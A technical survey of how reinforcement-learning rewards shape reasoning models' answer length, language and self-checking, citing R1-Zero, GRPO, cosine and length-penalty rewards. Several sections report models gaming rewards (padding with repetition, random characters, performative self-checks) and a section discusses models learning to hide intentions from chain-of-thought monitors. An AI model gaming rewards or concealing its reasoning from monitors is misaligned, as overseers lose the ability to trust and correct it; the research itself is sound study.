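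Removing the KL penalty allows other factors to lengthen answers, as it did in Open-Reasoner-Zero. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, describes a test from Skywork-OR1 in which the penalty pulled the model back towards its reference model until the two barely differed, and AIME scores stopped improving. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and still made substantial gains.

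Longer answers do not always account for the improvement in quality. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) applied GRPO to translation without a KL penalty. Answer length fell at first and then rose gradually, but most of the improvement in quality came in the first 400 steps, before the main growth in length. Translation probably benefits less from long reasoning than competition mathematics does.

A KL term can also drive training updates when the reward gives no signal. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four problems it could not solve, so every advantage was zero and only the KL term remained. The model soon wrote fewer than 80 tokens per answer. They suggest that short answers incur a smaller penalty, but this explanation is incomplete because a model that still matches its reference has a penalty of zero at any length. Something else must have moved the model away from its reference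 first.

### Difficulty and the length limit

Fatemi and colleagues expect answers to lengthen on problems the model almost never solves and shorten on those it sometimes solves. They tested the second prediction on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved 38%, 25% and 16% of the time. With both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose and answers became shorter on every set. The first prediction fits Zeng and colleagues' run with Mistral-7B on hard problems, in which answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. The shortening may depend on the starting model. Fatemi and colleagues began with one that already wrote thousands of tokens, many of them redundant, while a base model that writes a few hundred has less to cut and more to gain from checking its work.

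The length limit also restrains growth. Han and colleagues point out that GRPO lowers the probability of every token in an answer cut off at the limit. Raising the limit removes this penalty and lets such answers continue, and both effects probably contributed to the jump in the length of R1-Zero's answers.

Like the Ring-Zero team, Mu and colleagues raised the token limit in stages, from 8,192 to 16,384 to 24,576. They took this schedule from an earlier project, which had found that most overlong answers were wrong or endlessly repetitive. Their model scored 36.4% on AIME 2024 after training at the lowest limit alone and 40.5% after all three stages, though by then it had also trained for longer.

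Training on easier problems can reverse much of the growth in answer length, even without a reward for brevity. Fatemi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation further with PPO on eight MATH problems. Its average answer length on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. On AIME 2024, length fell from 12,104 to 6,752 tokens and accuracy from 32.5% to 30.0%, a drop equivalent to less than one problem.

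## Rewards that lengthen or shorten the reasoning

Developers can also control length directly by making the reward depend on it, partly because a reward for correctness alone can make answers too long to finish. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. They then trained both with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The context window held 16,384 tokens, of which 14,336 were available for the answer. Answers grew until many hit this limit before reaching a result, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

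The share of answers that hit the length limit leveled off below 100% because cut-off answers receive no reward, but this did not prevent the collapse.

### The cosine reward

Yeo and colleagues' remedy was a reward that depends on both correctness and length. For an answer of *L* tokens and a limit of *M*, it is

R = r_end + ½ (r_start − r_end) (1 + cos(πL/M)),

where r_start is the reward at length 0 and r_end is the reward just below the limit. For right answers, the reward falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as length increases. For wrong answers, it rises from −10 to 0. Any answer that reaches the limit gets −10. With a limit of 14,336 tokens, this gives:

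| Answer length | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1.95 | −9.53 |
| 12,000 tokens | 1.06 | −0.64 |
| 14,336 tokens (the limit) | −10 | −10 |

Writing the extra 10,000 tokens lowers the reward for a right answer by 0.89 and raises the reward for a wrong one by 8.89. Even if the extra tokens did not improve accuracy, writing them would therefore raise the model's average reward on any question that it answers correctly less than 91% of the time.

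The reward also affects how sure the model must be before it stops. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. Stopping near the start earns 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 83%. At 12,000 tokens, *p* only has to be above 38%. Zero is a reasonable comparison because a wrong answer just below the limit earns about zero.

Yeo and colleagues call the effect "trained risk aversion" and tested this explanation by changing the reward for right answers. As answers got longer, that reward fell from 6 to 5 in one run and from 10 to 9 in another. Both runs used the same rewards for wrong answers. The threshold near the start is therefore 62.5% in the first run and 50% in the second. The model wrote longer answers in the first run, as the explanation predicts. However, the explanation assumes that further reasoning would not improve the answer. If it would,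 a larger reward for right answers would also give the model more reason to keep reasoning.

In a third run, the reward for correct answers rose from 0 to 10 as the answers got longer. The answers quickly became much longer, and the model finished within the context window less often.

The original cosine reward kept both length and accuracy much steadier than the plain reward did. Training the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the plain reward collapsed. The cosine reward with a repetition penalty raised the model's score from 84.0% to 85.9% on MATH-500 and from 24.4% to 26.9% on AIME 2024. The AIME gain is less than one problem, so the main benefit was avoiding the collapse.

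### Repetition

With enough training, the model learned an easier way to lengthen its wrong answers, which was to repeat itself on hard questions. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches. Low accuracy made the repetition worse, because the cosine reward favours longer answers only when they are wrong.

Yeo and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the reward for every token in a repeat of an earlier 40-token sequence. An answer that repeats 200 tokens loses 10 points, the most a wrong answer can gain from length. The penalty shortened the answers and improved test scores.

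The repetition penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves. Yeo and colleagues reduced its weight by 1% for each token before the repetition, leaving 37% at 100 tokens and less than 1% at 500. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.7% to 57.8%. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is only about a third of a problem. When they discounted the correctness reward at the same rate, MATH-500 accuracy dropped to 47.9%, below the 50.4% before reinforcement learning.

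### Rewards that favour long answers

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried rewarding length whether or not the answer was right:

R = L/M + 1 if the answer is right, and L/M − 1 if it is wrong.

Right answers earn at least 1 and wrong ones at most 0, so a right answer always scores higher. Even so, as answers grew longer, fewer of them finished within the window, which lowered accuracy. Chen and colleagues concluded that longer reasoning results from better performance rather than causing it, and that developers should let it emerge on its own.

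The formula has two weaknesses that may explain the result. First, if all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, their scores differ only because of length, so an algorithm that compares answers within a group, such as GRPO, trains the model only to write more. Second, if the program counts an unfinished answer as wrong, that answer gets 0, the highest score a wrong answer can get, whereas the cosine reward gives it −10.

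A later attempt, *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), had better results. It sets a target length for each question, equal to the length of the starting model's answer plus a fixed increase. A wrong answer that falls short of the target loses 0.3/9,000 of a point per missing token, so an answer 3,000 tokens short loses 0.1 points. This penalty doesn't apply to right answers or to wrong answers that reach the target. A second penalty applies when the same ten-token sequence occurs more than ten times.

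They added both terms to GSPO and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests:

| Base model | GSPO (%) | GSPO with the length reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.4 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 56.3 | 58.8 |

With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 43.6% to 46.9%, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 18.7% to 16.4%. Part of the gain with GSPO may come from offsetting that algorithm's bias towards short answers.

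Without the repetition penalty, accuracy still improved, but the model padded its answers with repeated text. Training was steady when the target length was raised 100 or 500 tokens above the starting length, but raising it by 8,000 at once led to endless repetition. Wang and colleagues also tried directly rewarding the number of different ten-token sequences. The model then produced random characters and irrelevant typesetting symbols, and accuracy fell.

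### Penalties for long answers

Most work on length rewards tries to make answers shorter. A plain correctness reward gives the same score to a correct answer of 50 tokens as to one of 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, so it does not directly encourage brevity. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden et al., 2025) cites an extreme case of the resulting "overthinking", in which DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote more than 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?", repeatedly going over the same steps.

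The mildest remedy is DAPO's gradual penalty near the length limit, but even this can have a large effect. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, used it while training a 32-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions. The average answer fell from 1,428 tokens to 245, then recovered to 465. Some answers were badly written and seemed to contain made-up material, and length dropped sharply again late in training. Adly and colleagues switched to the cosine reward with a repetition penalty, after which answers gradually grew longer. They did not publish test scores comparing the two versions, so they based their preference on the training curves and on reading the answers.

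Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from early 2025, was trained with a relative length penalty. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes the penalty as depending on where an answer's length falls between the shortest and the longest in its group. Because some answer in the group is always the longest, the penalty keeps pushing the model to shorten its answers even after they have become brief.

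### RLOO-LP and ALP

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, introduced a relative penalty with adjustable strength, which later work calls RLOO-LP. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right one earns

R = 1 − α × σ( (L − mean) ÷ standard deviation ),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of right answers to the same question. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. As long as α is below 1, every right answer earns more than a wrong one.

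Xiang and colleagues' adaptive length penalty (ALP) instead charges for each token, at a rate that depends on how often the model solves the question:

R = C − β × L × max(s, 1/G).

*C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *s* is the share of right answers in the group, and *G* is the number of answers. The 1/G term keeps a small penalty on questions that the model never solves.

Suppose a model gives 16 answers per question, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.0001. On an easy question, 14 answers are right, and they average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500. On a hard question, 2 answers are right, at 7,500 and 12,500 tokens, so their average is 10,000 and their standard deviation is 2,500.

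| Right answer | RLOO-LP reward | ALP reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1,500 tokens | 0.946 | 0.869 |
| Easy, 2,500 tokens | 0.854 | 0.781 |
| Hard, 7,500 tokens | 0.946 | 0.906 |
| Hard, 12,500 tokens | 0.854 | 0.844 |

The penalty for an extra 1,000 tokens is about 0.09 on the easy question under either method. On the hard question, it is about 0.018 under RLOO-LP and 0.0125 under ALP. The RLOO-LP penalty is smaller on the hard question because the answers vary more in length, and the ALP penalty is smaller because the model seldom succeeds.

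ALP also applies its length penalty to wrong answers, so a wrong answer of 12,500 tokens to the hard question gets a reward of −0.156. A right answer can therefore score lower than a wrong one. On the easy question, this happens if the right answer is more than about 11,400 tokens longer.

Arora and Zanette trained the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation with their penalty for only 100 steps. Answers became about 50% shorter on GSM8K with similar accuracy, 30% shorter on MATH with a loss of about one point, and 16% shorter on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy. The penalty depends on an answer's length relative to other answers to the same question, so this suggests that the answers to easy problems contained more text that the model could drop.

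Xiang and colleagues used a length penalty called ALP to halve the tokens used by DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small open-weight reasoning model, without a significant loss of accuracy. The original model used 2.4 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, compared with 5.35 times for the ALP version and 4.57 times for a model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty. But these tests capped answers at 4,096 tokens or fewer. Chen and colleagues found that another 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 6,987 tokens in its correct answers to AIME 2024, so the cap probably cut off many of the original model's attempts and biased the comparison towards shorter reasoning.

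Some of the reduction in length in such studies may also come from the training itself. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), GRPO with a limit of 4,096 tokens shortened answers even without a length penalty. Adding the penalty shortened them further and preserved accuracy on MATH-500.

### Why length penalties can collapse under GRPO

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make even a tiny length penalty very strong. If all 16 answers to a question are right, they all have the same reward for correctness, and ALP's charge is the only difference between them. The advantage is then

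Aᵢ = −(Lᵢ − mean length) ÷ standard deviation of length.

Because the coefficient β cancels out, training pushes the model towards shorter answers at full strength on every question it always solves, however small β is.

The same formula also cancels ALP's reduction of the length penalty for hard questions when all 16 answers are wrong. Training then favours the shortest wrong answer, which teaches the model to give up early. Developers can avoid both cases by discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, as DAPO does, or by using RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) used RLOO because models had collapsed abruptly in earlier studies that combined GRPO with length penalties.

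Another safeguard is to apply the length penalty only to right answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports that this makes training more stable but leaves the reason open. A partial explanation is that if all 16 answers in a group are wrong and none is penalised for length, their rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the model.

Other developers adjust the strength of the penalty during training. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening correct answers to prevent an early "length collapse", and another method changes the penalty based on the model's current accuracy.

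### Training to a requested length

A developer can also let the user set the length of the reasoning. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) put a target length in the prompt and rewarded the model for answering correctly and for keeping to that length. One version was trained to match the exact number of tokens, and the other to treat it as a maximum. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-4o when both reasoned at the same length, which suggests that training for long reasoning had also improved its short reasoning.

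The South Korean model HyperCLOVA X THINK was also trained with both rewards. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact version, then about 100 with the maximum version to shorten the reasoning where possible. The requested lengths ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, compared with 100 to 4,000 in Aggarwal and Welleck's work.

The drawback is that the user has to guess how hard a question is. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the exact-length model used almost the same number of tokens on easy and hard problems, and the maximum-length model used only 1.36 times as many on hard problems as on easy ones. Both had lost some of the original model's tendency to write more on hard problems.

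### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Most comparisons of length rewards use models with different training data and starting points. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models under matched conditions and varied only the method and strength of length control. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, they tested two losses without a length penalty, RLOO-LP, ALP and a method that gives shorter correct answers more weight. For Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, they used DAPO's loss with and without ALP. All runs had a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and runs on the same model and task had the same number of steps.

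On many of the tests, accuracy rose with average length and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version with ALP scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens and the version without a penalty scored 19.5% at over 12,000. The difference is about one and a half problems, averaged over 64 attempts per problem. Comparing the best of several ALP runs with a single unpenalised run probably overstates the benefit a little. On Qwen3-1.7B, the unpenalised version was as good as the best ALP version or slightly better.

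The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy peaked at an intermediate answer length on all four mathematics tests and on programming problems, whichever penalty Nohara and colleagues used. Doubling the answer limit to about 64,000 tokens during testing did not remove the decline at long lengths, so unfinished answers were not the main cause. The models with the shortest answers were still less accurate when every run had the same computing time, so their lower accuracy did not come from training on fewer tokens.

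The most common answer among a model's samples kept becoming more accurate as the reasoning grew longer, even where the accuracy of single answers levelled off or fell. To see how this can happen, suppose a model with short reasoning solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 30%, and gives the same wrong answer to the second in a further 40%. Its average accuracy is 60%, and its most common answer is right on only the first problem. With longer reasoning, it might solve the two problems in 65% and 45% of attempts, with its wrong answers scattered. Its average accuracy falls to 55%, but its most common answer is now right on both.

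Nohara and colleagues measured the scatter as the share of samples that differ from the most common answer. In most settings it was high for very short reasoning, lowest near the length that gave the best accuracy, and high again for very long reasoning. With short reasoning, the model had often not settled on any answer. With long reasoning, the most common answer was increasingly likely to be right, but individual attempts strayed from it. The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. Medium-length reasoning may be better for someone who asks once, while someone who takes a vote over many samples may gain from longer reasoning, which requires much more computation.

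These results are compatible with the gains Wang and colleagues got from longer answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the same models, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so its answers were probably still short enough to benefit from more length.

Nohara and colleagues also tried to shorten answers without changing the reward, by training on only the 8 shortest of 16 answers. The method's developers had reported that it shortened answers, but in this study answers became longer than in ordinary training. A likely reason is that the filter discards long wrong answers, so training no longer reduces their probability.

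### What shortening costs on hard problems

On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy for two of the models was still rising at the longest answer lengths. From the version with the shortest answers to the one with the longest, it rose from 27.4 to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3 to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. A length penalty chosen for its results on easier tests would have lowered these models' accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to eight points.

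The 22-point gap between Ring-Zero's shortest and middle settings on AIME 2026 shows a similar cost at a much larger scale.

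## Rewards for language, layout and visible self-checking

A reward that checks only the final answer gives two correct solutions the same score, even if one is clear and the other switches languages mid-sentence. Developers who want readable reasoning have to add terms to the reward or fine-tune the model on readable examples.

### The format reward

The format reward in *DeepSeek-R1* checks that the model encloses its reasoning in a pair of tags, so that software can separate the reasoning from the answer. DeepSeek gave it the same weight as the accuracy reward. If each is worth one point, the model earns as much for a wrong answer with the tags as for a correct answer without them.

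This matters less than it seems to, because GRPO scores each answer only relative to the others in its group. If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong but 8 of them use the tags, those 8 get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, so the model learns the layout even from questions it cannot solve. Once all 16 use the tags, the extra point raises every score equally and has no effect on the advantages.

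Hu and colleagues used no format reward because their correctness reward was enough to teach the model to use the tags. Their prompt made this easier: it describes the tags, includes a warning that a program will extract the answer, and ends with the opening tag for the reasoning, so the model only has to continue. They argue that more complicated rewards are unnecessary and leave room for reward hacking. However, their method needs a base model that sometimes puts a correct answer where the program looks for it.

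A prompt can also suggest phrases for the model to use. Chen and colleagues compared a short prompt like DeepSeek's with a long one that described checking and revising and recommended phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait". After training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was about equally accurate with either prompt but wrote shorter answers with the long one. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did better with the short prompt, perhaps because it could not follow the longer instructions.

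### Keeping the reasoning in one language

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. Its base model's training data included both languages, and a program that checks only the final number gives the same score regardless of the language used before it. If successful attempts happen to switch languages, training reinforces the switching too.

For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

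R = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought.

If a chain of thought for an English question has 2,000 words, 1,500 of them English, the language reward is 0.75. A correct answer adds one point, for a total of 1.75, excluding the format reward. A solution entirely in English earns 2 if it is correct and 1 if it is wrong. A correct solution can therefore never score below a wrong one, although a correct solution with no English ties with a wrong one entirely in English.

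On questions that the model always solves, GRPO gives this small term a large effect, as it does with small length penalties. If eight answers are correct, seven of them entirely in English and the eighth 90% in English, the seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. The advantages would be the same if the eighth were 99% in English.

DeepSeek tested the reward on its 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. The model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward but stayed consistent throughout training with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people find the more consistent output easier to read.

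Mixing languages can help a model reason, which may explain the loss. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) stopped a model from switching languages in its answers. With Chinese prompts, forcing the model to write only in Chinese lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.6 points. But the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in questions like those in China's college entrance examination, where the model was stronger in Chinese but still tended to switch to English.

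*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and more on harder questions and in science and mathematics. The languages in the text matched those in the model's internal representations, which suggests that the model moves towards the languages it processes most easily. All of DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning questions were in English or Chinese, so the training never rewarded R1 for staying in a third language.

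### Why R1 says "I"

R1's conversational voice comes largely from the cold start. DeepSeek had people rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, then gave these examples to a language model, which rewrote many more. DeepSeek preferred first-person reasoning that started with understanding the problem, followed by reflection and verification. When a chain of thought mixed languages, DeepSeek-V3 translated it into the language of the question.

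R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose this style because users find it more intuitive and engaging, but warns that it may also lead to "unwarranted trust". DeepSeek attributes the vivid style mainly to its own engineering and says it does not show human-like intelligence. Phrases like "Hmm, let me check" in R1's output are therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

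DeepSeek also controlled the layout in the second round of fine-tuning. It discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. In its style rules, it asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting, and told the model to start from the user's situation, including unstated needs. According to DeepSeek, this kind of reasoning helped the model notice what a request required, such as a particular answer format.

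### Paying for visible self-checking

Developers can also reward signs of careful reasoning. Chen and colleagues counted five words, "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", and set the reward to

R = min(A, 20)/20 + 1 if the answer is right, and min(A, 20)/20 − 1 if it is wrong,

where *A* is the count. A right answer with five of these words earns 1.25, and a wrong one with 20 or more earns 0. The cap was meant to stop the model from simply repeating the words. Answers grew longer, and this was the only one of their methods for encouraging length that did not noticeably hurt performance. But the reward cannot distinguish a real check from a sentence that happens to contain "but", and once every answer in a group reaches 20 it has no effect.

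A rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model applies to the solution, can cover more than single words. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics to discourage solutions that jump to the right answer without a valid derivation. Training on rubric scores beat training on final answers alone across four mathematics benchmarks and reduced these jumps by 71%.

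*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that visible self-correction and repeated checking raise rubric scores, so models learn to produce too much of both without improving their answers. Its method scores each step separately and applies that score only to the tokens in that step. It also normalises the rubric and correctness scores separately before adding the two advantages. The paper concludes that gaming the rubric then cannot inflate an answer's overall advantage. This seems too strong, because a higher rubric score still raises the sum.

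*LongTraceRL* (2026) trains models to reason over long documents and rewards them based on how many of the relevant names and facts an answer mentions. The reward applies only when the final answer is correct, because a model could otherwise earn it by listing everything in the documents. A model can still increase its reward by adding names to a correct answer.

In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own criteria for its reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours, and a separate model judges whether each chain of thought meets them. A criterion counts only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates with a correct answer at above 0.2. If 4 of 8 attempts are right, and 3 of the right ones and 1 of the wrong ones meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts.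 The model earns between 0 and 1 for its reasoning, plus 1 for a right answer or minus 1 for a wrong one. It also earns a reward for writing criteria that meet both conditions.

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on AIME 2024 and 48.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 34.8% and 46.6% when trained on correctness alone. The 4-billion-parameter model scored the same on AIME 2024 with either training method. These are small gains for a method that requires extra generation. Sheng and colleagues also found that accuracy improved when they rewarded only the criteria, "without any outcome rewards". Correct answers still influenced training indirectly, because they determined which criteria counted.

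### Readability when only the answer counts

Reasoning can be grammatical and still be of little use to a reader, so the results depend on what researchers measure. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two measures. Causal importance (CIR) shows how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once:

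CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T).

Here *T* is the number of reasoning tokens and pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first *k* of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A CIR near 0 means the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason. Sufficiency (SR) measures whether the reasoning is complete enough to follow. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the reasoning with the answer removed and works out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers agree.

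Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzles and problems, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer immediately was about 5 points more accurate than one trained to reason first. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason first was 18 points more accurate. The reasoning deteriorated mainly where the model did not need it. On matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could improve while the written steps shrank to a vague plan.

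Fine-tuning on a few good examples before reinforcement learning prevented much of this, which is a better reason for a cold start than a pleasant tone. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 64 explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the fine-tuning, and SR was about 0.65, compared with below 0.1.

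*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's worked solutions. Three small models read the first part of each chain of thought, without the question, and predicted which answer it would reach. A negative score in the last column of the table means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

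| Base model | Accuracy before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 79 | 63 | +0.02 |

The pattern held when they compared versions with similar accuracy. They suggest that wording drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. They tested only three models on one set of easy problems, so other differences between the models could also explain the result. In one of their examples, a Llama solution confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which may just be a weak model's mistake.

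Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that readable reasoning may reduce performance. The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion, because they measure drift over the reasoning and the answer together, as the KL divergence from human text. If people give a wrong answer 10% of the time, a model that makes this answer ever less likely drifts without limit, even if its reasoning stays readable. They reply that on problems people cannot solve, human-like reasoning would lead to wrong answers, so a correct answer after such reasoning would mean that the words had changed their meaning. But a model can also find a new argument and explain it in ordinary words. No experiment has tested the theorem yet, and DeepSeek's language reward reduced coding accuracy only slightly.

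Finished models' legibility scores can depend on the test. An AI grader in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rated the text of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B above 99% for legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could solve a problem after reading part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for helping weaker readers, while R1 ranked third. More accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B evidently writes clear sentences but leaves out steps that a weaker reader needs. R1's good results are weak evidence of what correctness rewards do alone, because DeepSeek also did a lot to make its reasoning readable.

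### Whether to reward the reasoning at all

The main argument against doing so comes from safety monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's reasoning to catch harmful plans. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalising particular content teaches a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. They want developers to measure and publish how legible the reasoning is. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that pressure on the reasoning can also arise by accident, when a grader meant to judge only the answer also sees the reasoning.

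DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but its reward model for harmlessness scored the reasoning as well. Davies and Bearman's argument implies that the harmlessness reward could have taught R1 to leave harmful thoughts out of its written reasoning.

The case for such rewards is that a correctness reward doesn't protect readability either. Yu and colleagues found that adding either CIR or SR to the reward generally improved both, with no loss of accuracy. The gain in SR remained after they removed any restatement of the question from the reasoning, so copying the question does not fully explain it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also favours training for reasoning that is easier to monitor, but without direct feedback from a monitor, so that the model does not learn to evade a particular one. It concedes that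 no training objective can guarantee this.

The objection is strongest against rewards that punish specific thoughts. A reward for staying in English gives a model little incentive to conceal anything, and a reward for sufficiency encourages it to write down more. But a model could raise its CIR simply by delaying its decision, and a measure used as a reward is no longer an independent check. The puzzles in Yu and colleagues' experiments also gave the model no reason to hide anything, so the results cannot show whether such rewards would keep its reasoning honest on tasks where it had one.

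## Reflection, backtracking and verification in the trained models

R1-Zero's reward did not depend on whether the model checked its work, but as training went on, its answers contained more and more passages that look like checking. Verification means testing a result, for example by putting a solution back into the equation. Backtracking means giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another. Reflection is a looser term for any passage in which a model goes back over what it has written, whether or not it finds a mistake. Such passages often open with "wait", "however" or "let me check". Many studies count these words instead of the behaviour because the words are easier to count.

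A model can use words associated with reflection without reflecting. Liu and colleagues give the example of a solution that includes the instruction to "check again" but is only trying one value after another from a list. Models can also keep the behaviour after they stop putting it into words. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained a model on number puzzles and saw comments like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" disappear late in training, although the model still tried combinations until one worked.

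### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek had three people draw up a list of ten reflective words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

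The best-known example comes from an intermediate version of the model, working on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After squaring and rearranging, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides as it had before, and the excerpt breaks off. DeepSeek presents this as evidence that a model given only the right incentives can develop advanced strategies by itself, but the excerpt doesn't show the model finding an error.

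The word counts are also hard to interpret because the answers grew so much longer. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct answers to MATH questions averaged 4,965 characters, eight times as long as the base model's 621. If DeepSeek counted words per answer, longer answers alone could account for a five- to sevenfold rise. They can't account for the rise of "wait", which started near zero. But "wait" became more common at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, at step 8,200, which left more room for second attempts.

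Hu and colleagues saw a similar change in Open-Reasoner-Zero. They looked for answers containing "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" or "however". Around step 680, the reward, the average length of all answers and the average length of correct answers with these words all began to rise faster. The researchers also read answers from after that point and found more pronounced reflection. Throughout training, correct answers with these words were longer than the average answer. Hu and colleagues interpret this as the model using more thinking time, but longer answers are more likely to contain these words in any case.

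### Where "wait" comes from

Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote reflective passages, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Other base models did too, but their wording varied. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check", while Llama models more often wrote "think again", probably because their training texts differed.

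Yeo and colleagues searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for phrases typical of an "aha moment". Many of the matches were in forum threads, where people propose approaches, find mistakes and start again. Models may therefore have learned long chains of thought partly from human discussions, though forums make up much of the collection, so many matches there would be expected anyway.

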